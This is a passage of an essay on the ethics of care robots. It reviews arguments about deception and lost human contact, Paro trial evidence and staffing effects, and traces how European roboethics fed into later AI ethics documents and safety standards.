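Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, accept that some people will feel loved by robots and be happy as a result. They argue that this happiness usually depends on the mistaken belief, perhaps unconscious, that the robot cares, whereas people want to be cared for, not just to believe that they are. They borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a machine that would give someone a convincing illusion of a better life, which most of us would refuse to live in. They conclude that comfort from a robot is no real gain in well-being either, and that anyone who tries to provide it is deceiving a vulnerable person. Robert Sparrow had been harsher in *The march of the robot dogs*, where he wrote that such attachment requires "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort".

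Their other main argument is about money. Staff account for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so the Sparrows expect managers to use robots to employ fewer people, whatever the designers intended. Yet the jobs that look easiest to automate may provide a resident's only regular human contact. A cleaner, for example, chats while she works and asks where the photographs should go. The Sparrows think that even such small decisions matter because another person is taking the resident's wishes seriously, which a robot could not do even if it put the photographs in the same place.

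Amanda and Noel Sharkey raised further concerns in *Granny and the robots*. Robots that lift people without consulting them could make them feel like objects. A monitoring robot might come in while someone is in the bath, and a person with Alzheimer's disease would probably forget that it was watching. A robot might also stop an old woman from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. That could prevent a broken hip, but the same reasoning would justify taking away her cakes, and the Sharkeys warn of a slope towards "authoritarian robotics". They had raised similar worries about robot nannies, noting that small children and adults often bond during the dull and dirty parts of childcare.

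Matthias Scheutz argued in his chapter of Lin and colleagues' collection *Robot ethics* that people become attached even to robot vacuum cleaners, which have no feelings for them, and that a company could exploit this one-sided bond, for example by having a robot recommend its products. Owners may find it hard to refuse a robot even when they know it feels nothing.

### Compared with what?

The Sharkeys also note that care without robots can be undignified. They quote a British parliamentary report in which a woman visits her husband in hospital and finds him almost in tears because he has been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse tells her not to worry, since "we would have changed the sheets". A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he asked would have protected his dignity better than the staff did. Some people might also prefer a machine for such intimate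 tasks.

In their chapter of *Robot ethics*, Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson made the general case for care robots using the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which measures how well people live by what they are actually able to do and be. On this view, a robot is good for a woman if it lets her wash or visit a friend without waiting for help. It may also be good for her daughter, who can then visit because she wants to rather than to do the lifting.

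The Sparrows think that comparing robots with neglect misrepresents the choice, because the same money could pay for more human care. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of older people would question roboticists and their critics at length and then vote. They expect the voters to reject most care robots. Comparing robots with human care is right for deciding how to spend a public budget, but it is less help to the man in the hospital bed, who needs the toilet now and cannot change how the budget is spent.

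### Does the deception argument need a false belief?

The Sharkeys think the Sparrows' deception argument oversimplifies. People readily treat objects as if they were alive without believing it, much as readers cry over characters they know are fictional. When the psychologist Sherry Turkle and her colleagues showed children how two robots worked, the children still saw them as possible friends. Some benefits do not depend on what the user believes. One 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he got an Aibo robot dog, because it gave them something to talk about.

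In a footnote, the Sparrows concede that people might enjoy a robot without any delusion. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company. That may be true, but it is a claim about how much good the robot does, not about deception, and a trial can test it.

Some users really are mistaken, and a false belief can cause distress as well as comfort. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh says that people have thought a robot pet was dead when its battery ran out. But even for these users, Nozick's example is not enough to support the Sparrows' conclusion. It shows that people want more from life than pleasant experiences, not that pleasant experiences are worthless. A frightened woman who calms down while stroking what she takes to be a seal has not gained a friend, but she is better off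 because she is less frightened. If she has advanced dementia, she may have no settled belief about the seal. The concern then is how the staff behave, above all whether they treat her calm as a reason to leave her alone.

The argument from lost contact is the stronger of the two because it applies even if nobody is fooled and can be checked against what care homes do.

### What the trials found

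Moyle and colleagues ran what was then the largest trial of Paro, with 415 residents in 28 Queensland care homes, between June 2014 and May 2015. They randomised whole homes so that residents would not come across another group's seal. One group of 138 had Paro for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. Another 140 had the same sessions with Paro's robotic features turned off, which made it a plush toy. The remaining 137 had their usual care. The researchers let residents do as they liked with the seal, because in earlier studies a person had led the sessions and might have caused the effect.

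The table gives the results after ten weeks, mostly from coded video. The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome | Paro against switched-off toy | Paro against usual care | Toy against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| More talking | 0.29 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
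| More pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 | No significant difference |
| Less time without visible emotion | No significant difference | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on video | No significant difference | 0.12 | No significant difference |
| Less agitation, rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Paro's robotic features clearly drew residents' attention, but there was little evidence in the trial that they improved mood or agitation more than the toy did. Paro gave more pleasure than the toy in the first week (an effect of 0.59), but this advantage had faded by the fifth week, which suggests it came from novelty. Some residents in both seal groups became angrier early on, in some cases because a researcher had interrupted them or taken the seal away. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough when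 money is short, and that Paro should not replace staff time.

If Paro's comfort came mainly from the illusion of life, switching it off should have removed most of the benefit. The trial provides only weak evidence that it did. The trial can't settle the question because a resident may mistake a motionless toy for a sleeping animal, and the researchers didn't record what residents believed, only how they behaved.

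Later research has not made the case much stronger. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised studies with 2,476 people, including children with autism and old people with dementia. Of the seven outcomes they pooled, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). That result lost significance in five of the six analyses that each left out one study. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for that outcome and very low for the other six, including quality of life, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

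Other reviews are more favourable. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* pools 20 randomised trials and reports a small overall benefit of 0.286. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews from December 2025, includes a meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues in which agitation and mood improved but depression and quality of life did not. Kim and Jeon mixed very different patients, which may have hidden a benefit for some of them. They also used a stricter statistical correction, which is sensible when only four to seven trials measure each outcome. Together, the reviews suggest that robots like Paro calm or cheer some people with dementia a little, but nobody has shown that the robots make these people's lives better overall.

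*Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a 2025 scoping review, describes an article on social robots as one of the very few that discussed ethics.

### Do care robots save staff time?

Governments and manufacturers hope that the same device can make care both cheaper and better. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* (2023) calls this the "double-benefit argument". Japan is the obvious place to look for evidence because it is short of care workers.

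Inoue and colleagues tested Paro in six Japanese group homes in 2019 and 2020. Staff put it on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, and stepped in only if someone monopolised it. After a month, the burden that staff reported had fallen by 3.29 points more in the homes with three weekly sessions than in those with one. This evidence is weak because the trial had no group without a robot, and the pandemic ended it early, with 85 residents instead of the planned 147. The group with more sessions also had milder symptoms from the start, and one of the researchers works for AIST, which developed Paro. The burden score measures how distressing staff find residents' symptoms, so it cannot show whether the robot saved working hours.

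Studies of other robots in Japan give reason to doubt this. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at a care home use Paro, a lifting machine and the humanoid Pepper, and reported in his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan* that the robots created extra work because staff had to fetch, clean and supervise them. One resident became so attached to Paro that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, the kind of bond Scheutz had worried about. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka compared Japanese nursing homes in a 2021 working paper and found that adopting robots increased the number of care workers, mainly on flexible contracts.

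So far, the Sparrows' prediction that robots would replace staff has not come true in Japan. But Japanese care homes struggle to fill vacancies, so they may have had few workers to replace. Managers in other countries might behave differently, and staff numbers do not measure how much time employees spend talking to residents.

### Robots that talk

The early papers were about robots that made poor company. In 2006 the Sparrows wrote that no existing robot could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. The Sharkeys describe a Japanese care home whose residents tired of the ifbot, which talked using stored patterns, after about a month. The home's director said, "Stuffed animals are more popular". Robert Sparrow later acknowledged, in *Robots in aged care*, that technical progress could make such pessimism outdated. It has done so for conversation,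 because a robot with a large language model can talk about almost anything for as long as the user likes.

This makes the deception problem worse. Paro's users have to interpret its squeaks, but a talking robot can falsely say "I missed you", and listeners cannot hear Veruggio's star for machine emotion. Even a user who knows that it is a machine may be wrong about what it understands, and may rely on it to recognise that her chest pain is serious. In *We Need To Talk About Deception*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) therefore put more weight on harm, arguing that an illusion of sentience or cognition encourages misplaced trust. They want legislation to prevent the damage.

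Human carers deceive people with dementia too. When a woman asks for her dead mother, a carer may answer that she will come tomorrow. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses whether robots should tell such "white lies", which is becoming more feasible as language models improve. If the lie spares her from grieving again each time she asks, it is hard to see why it would be worse from a robot. But a carer who knows the woman can judge whether she would rather hear the truth that day, whereas a robot's manufacturer would probably set one policy for thousands of strangers.

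The manufacturer also decides how long a companion robot lasts. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would stop working because the robot depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend.

The privacy problem has also grown. The Sharkeys worried mainly about cameras, although they noted that a hard drive could already record the rest of an old person's life. A conversational robot also collects what its user confides, perhaps about her health, money or children, and it must store these things to be good company the next day. Encryption, which EURON's contributors recommended for humanoids, would keep out hackers but wouldn't stop the company that runs the robot from reading the conversations or sharing them with a son who pays for the robot.

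## How roboethics passed into AI ethics

A company that stores what a lonely woman confides raises the same problem whether she talks to a robot or a phone app. From about 2016, most people who worked on such problems called their subject "AI ethics". One account is that roboethicists gave the new field many of its questions and some of its people. Another is that AI ethics had separate origins and took over roboethics' subject matter. The European Union is a good test case for these accounts because it funded early work on roboethics, passed a general law on AI in 2024, and published a long series of documents in between.

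A citation shows that the writer at least knew of the earlier work, and a person who took part in both roboethics and AI ethics could have brought ideas from one to the other. Similarity alone is weak evidence of influence, because two committees considering the same machine will often have the same concerns.

### ETHICBOTS and the European Parliament

The EU funded a project called ETHICBOTS from 2005 to 2008, and its members presented it at the Genoa workshop that produced the Roadmap. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the University of Naples coordinated the project with nine partners, including Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica, Dario's university in Pisa and the French research centre CNRS in Toulouse. The partners were to study how people would live with software agents ("softbots"), robots, and bionic devices inside their bodies. So some roboethicists were already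 working on AI without a body in 2005, although the project's description uses Galván's "techno-ethical" rather than Veruggio's "roboethics".

The partners also planned to advise EU institutions. One of them, Rafael Capurro, a philosopher at a Stuttgart media university, sat until 2010 on the European Group on Ethics, the advisory body that the Roadmap's contributors wanted to take up roboethics. In *The Quest for Roboethics*, Capurro (2011) counts both ETHICBOTS and a later EU project, ETICA, as research on roboethics. ETICA was about emerging information technologies in general, so the term "roboethics" was already being applied to more than robots before "AI ethics" was a common phrase.

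The clearest documentary link comes from October 2016. The lawyer Nathalie Nevejans wrote a study of proposed robot laws for the European Parliament's Policy Department C, in which she credits Veruggio with the word, cites Sanremo and the Roadmap, and separates roboethics from machine ethics as he does. (She also has him coining the word at a EURON workshop in 2002, which runs together two events four years apart.)

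Nevejans then proposes "roboethical principles" based on human dignity. One is a right to refuse care from a robot, even a harmless one, because some people would find it unbearable to have a machine feed them. Another is that people should be able to make a robot obey them. If an order endangers the user, the robot should first give a warning the user can understand, and it may refuse outright only when the order endangers somebody else. Under this rule, the old woman in the Sharkeys' example could climb on her chair. The Roadmap has nothing as precise on the subject.

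But Nevejans's study cannot be the source of the draft's ethics, because Parliament's legal affairs committee had already written the draft when she commented on it. The committee had set up a working group in January 2015. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* acknowledges experts "from very diverse backgrounds" but does not name them. One likely channel for those ethics is RoboLaw, a project led from Dario's university, which published guidelines on regulating robotics in 2014.

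The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted in February 2017, is a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law. It covers "robotics and AI" together, but its definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which excludes pure software. An annex contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers that treats humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. Parliament also held that Asimov's laws must bind designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. This is Veruggio's position, but the resolution doesn't use his term "roboethics" or mention the Roadmap.

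The Roadmap had only listed liability as a problem, but Parliament proposed compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for victims whom no policy covers. It also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Nevejans had argued against this, asking why anyone would buy a care robot that could demand a salary. Parliament also added a model licence that forbids users to turn a robot into a weapon.

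### Artificial intelligence comes first

A year later, AI came before robotics in the title of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group discusses driverless cars and armed robots, asks developers to test for "emotional safety" as well as physical safety, and mentions a possible right to "meaningful human contact". But it gives equal attention to problems that can arise without robots, including biased training data, social scoring and the manipulation of voters.

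The statement's rapporteur was Jeroen van den Hoven, whose reply to Sparrow in the 2011 collection had argued that responsibility stays with the people behind a robot. The statement takes the same view more strongly: nobody can shift moral responsibility "in whatever sense" to a machine. Here an argument from robot ethics did pass into AI ethics, probably because van den Hoven made it in both texts. This is imperfect evidence of roboethics' influence, though, because he came to robots from the ethics of information technology.

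The group also puts "autonomous" in quotation marks throughout because it holds that only human beings have autonomy in the ethical sense. The marks serve the same purpose as Veruggio's star, but the group doesn't cite him, and a reader of Kant could have reached the idea independently.

The group lists the initiatives it considers prominent, including the IEEE's and Parliament's, and nearly all were less than three years old. It omits the Roadmap, although the Roadmap's contributors had asked for the group's attention twelve years earlier.

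The Commission announced in March 2018 that its own guidelines would build on the statement, according to a release carried on Wired-Gov. It gave the work to a 52-member expert group, which included the roboticists Raja Chatila and Sami Haddadin and also Luciano Floridi, whose "mind-less morality" was one of the Roadmap's four views of robots. The group's first draft received more than 500 comments. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and mentions robots mostly in passing.

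The same experts wrote a definition of AI which, as reproduced in the University of Bergen's *What is artificial intelligence?*, includes robotics as a branch of AI, alongside machine learning and machine reasoning. In 2006, EURON had instead listed AI as one of seven disciplines from which robotics was born. Anyone who accepted the new definition would naturally treat roboethics as part of AI ethics, regardless of which field came first.

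The AI Act of 2024, the last document in the series, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and briefly mentions robots as machines that must work safely in factories and in personal care. The Act does not mention roboethics, but a reader can follow references from it to the guidelines, the 2018 statement, Parliament's work of 2017 and finally the Roadmap. The last step depends on Nevejans's study, which was a commentary on the resolution and not part of it.

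### From the black box to the log

The Roadmap's demand for a recorder is the best single case for testing descent, because it is specific and reappears in later documents.

| Year and document | What it asks for | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, Roadmap | A recorder like an aircraft's black box | Commercial robots |
| 2017, Parliament's resolution | A "black box" recording every transaction and the logic behind decisions | Advanced robots |
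| 2018, European Group on Ethics | Transparency, with no recorder | "Autonomous" systems |
| 2019, expert group's guidelines | Documentation that lets people trace decisions | AI systems |
| 2024, AI Act | Automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime | High-risk AI systems |

The first two entries are very similar, and both use the image of a flight recorder. But Parliament gave no source for the image, which is an obvious one. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka also modelled their 2017 proposal for an "ethical black box" for robots on the flight recorder. Programmers had already been logging what their systems did for decades, for security and auditing, independently of roboethics.

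By 2019, "black box" had also acquired nearly the opposite meaning, and the guidelines use it for an algorithm whose workings even its developers cannot explain. tcworld's *Documenting trustworthy AI* quotes the experts' remedy, which includes "traceability, auditability and transparent communication on system capabilities". This traceability is meant to help people understand and challenge a decision, such as a refused loan, whereas the Roadmap's recorder was meant to show what a robot had done before an accident. The AI Act's logging duty partly serves both purposes, and it covers software that has no physical contact with people, such as programs that sort job applications.

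The AI Act resembles the Roadmap, but there is no proof that the Act drew on it. The closest match to the Roadmap's black box is in a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023. Under that regulation, a machine that learns must be able to record how its safety software reached its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year in case inspectors ask for them. This would apply, for example, to a humanoid museum guide that knocked down a visitor. The requirement may have come from safety engineering rather than from the Roadmap.

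### The IEEE, UNESCO and the Vatican

Outside the EU institutions, the strongest evidence that people moved from roboethics to AI ethics comes from the IEEE. Chatila had worked at CNRS in Toulouse, one of the ETHICBOTS partners. In 2014 and 2015 he was president of the IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, the parent of the 2004 roboethics committee. From 2016 he chaired the IEEE's new global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, which wrote the guidelines *Ethically Aligned Design*. The European Group on Ethics listed those guidelines first among prominent initiatives, and Chatila then joined the Commission's experts. However, the initiative was a new body run by the IEEE's standards association and open to people from any discipline, rather than the roboticists' committee under a new name.

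Around 2007, Veruggio wrote in The Engineer that he wanted international forums on roboethics sponsored by UNESCO and the EU. UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science published a report on robotics ethics in 2017. Four years later, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Under one paragraph of it, states are to develop guidelines for relations between humans and robots, with particular attention to the care of old people, toys and companion robots. That paragraph covers most of the dispute over care robots as part of AI ethics.

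The Vatican changed its vocabulary fastest. In February 2019 the Pontifical Academy for Life held a workshop called "Roboethics: Humans, Machines and Health". In February 2020 it signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. None of the Call's six principles, which include transparency and impartiality, is specific to robots. The Academy could not have abandoned its ideas about human dignity in a year, so the new label probably reflects a new topic and new partners, including two companies that sold software.

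### The roots that roboethicists did not plant

Much of AI ethics would exist even if the Sanremo symposium had never taken place. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was writing about the social effects of automatic machines in 1950, and computer ethics had its own journals and conferences by the 1990s. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", which showed how software could systematically disadvantage some people, for instance by listing one airline's flights ahead of its competitors'. Researchers studying fairness in machine learning started a series of workshops in 2014.

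The cases that brought this work to the public involved software rather than robots. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

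Roboethicists had not anticipated that a machine might treat groups differently because of the data it learned from. The Roadmap lists non-discrimination among its principles, but none of its eight fields has an entry on this problem. Roboethicists also did not start the wave of guidelines that followed. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 88% of them published after 2016. Transparency was the most common theme, followed by justice and fairness.

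Some of the likeness between the two fields comes from shared sources. The Roadmap draws on computer ethics, and its bibliography includes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of medical ethics. That book's four principles (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) are also the basis of Parliament's code for robotics engineers, and the 2019 guidelines contain a modified version of them. A roboethicist and an AI ethicist who both started from medical ethics would agree on a good deal even if neither had read the other's work.

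The second account therefore explains more of AI ethics as a whole, though the first is right about certain people and about the European Parliament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, first published in 2020, fits this reading. It treats the two subjects as one "very young field" without an authoritative overview, and offers the European Group on Ethics's statement as a promising outline. Sixteen years after Sanremo, others evidently did not see roboethics as the foundation of their work.

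### What happened to the body

The larger field of AI ethics brought gains. It covers decisions about millions of people who will never encounter a robot. Researchers can measure a difference in error rates between two groups, but they cannot measure most of the Roadmap's entries in this way. Lawmakers have also turned some of the field's principles into legal duties, with fines for violations.

The shift to AI ethics tended to leave out the robot's body. In *Ethics and robotics in the fourth industrial revolution*, Siciliano and Tamburrini (2019) accept that AI "has become the keyword" of the age but go on using "roboethics" for robots at work. Tamburrini, who had coordinated ETHICBOTS, and Siciliano point out that a robot strong enough for heavy work is strong enough to kill the person next to it, and may not detect that it has hit anyone. Besides improving the robot's reasoning, designers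 have to make the arm light, pad it, remove its edges and fit sensors that detect a collision. Siciliano and Tamburrini suggest adapting the car industry's measurements of skull injuries to set limits on a robot's speed and acceleration.

A robot that feeds a man who cannot use his hands may push the spoon too hard and break his tooth, even if its software treats every user equally, explains its choices and keeps his data private. He may also hate having a machine touch his face, as Nevejans foresaw. A guideline on "robust" AI could in principle cover the excessive force, but an engineer won't learn from it how much force a mouth can stand.

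### Roboethics under other names

Some roboticists have responded by again treating robot ethics as separate from AI ethics, usually under the name "responsible robotics". *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a seminar held in Germany in September 2023. It cites the coining of "roboethics", EURON's Roadmap and ETHICBOTS as the start of its own tradition. Its 31 authors include Chatila and Pericle Salvini, who worked on the refuse-collecting robot DustCart.

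Their main claim is that a robot is not just an AI system with a body. Many robots, including some that help people eat, use no AI, so rules about AI may not cover them. A robot that delivers pizza shares the pavement with pushchairs and people who have trouble walking. Unlike an app that a user has deleted, a robot can still be in the way after it is switched off.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues say that responsible robotics concerns the responsibility of humans, not machines, which is almost exactly Veruggio's definition of roboethics. They also repeat some of the Roadmap's weaknesses, such as listing privacy, safety, fairness and other values without ranking them. They are more candid about who took part, though, and acknowledge that most of them come from rich Western countries. They also acknowledge that they leave out the law.

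Safety rules now cover part of the old roboethics programme. Under the British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, designers should assess ethical hazards such as deception alongside physical ones. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine as well as the risk of being hit by it. Manufacturers will then have to deal with at least some psychological problems before selling a machine, whereas the Roadmap mostly proposed monitoring.

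Humanoids, the subject of the Roadmap's fullest entry, are again the hard case. The usual way to make an industrial robot safe in an emergency is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. By 2025 a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting safety rules for robots that must balance. An IEEE study group set out the further standards it thought humanoids would need on classification, stability and interaction with people.

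In *Twenty Years of Roboethics*, the abstract of a 2022 lecture, Veruggio writes that AI and personal service robots make it necessary to "reconsider the scope of this new applied ethics". He now hopes that designers will, if possible, build some capacity for ethical, legal and social discernment into the robots themselves. In *The Engineer* he had insisted that roboethics was not the ethics of robots, because they have no free will. He could reply that a programmed capacity is not a conscience, but roboethics would still have to include a good deal of machine ethics.

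He also asks how capable people will be of accepting "alien intelligences whose usefulness has already been proven". The trials of Paro and its successors do not justify calling their usefulness proven, and a care-home resident who refuses a robot may have understood it well.
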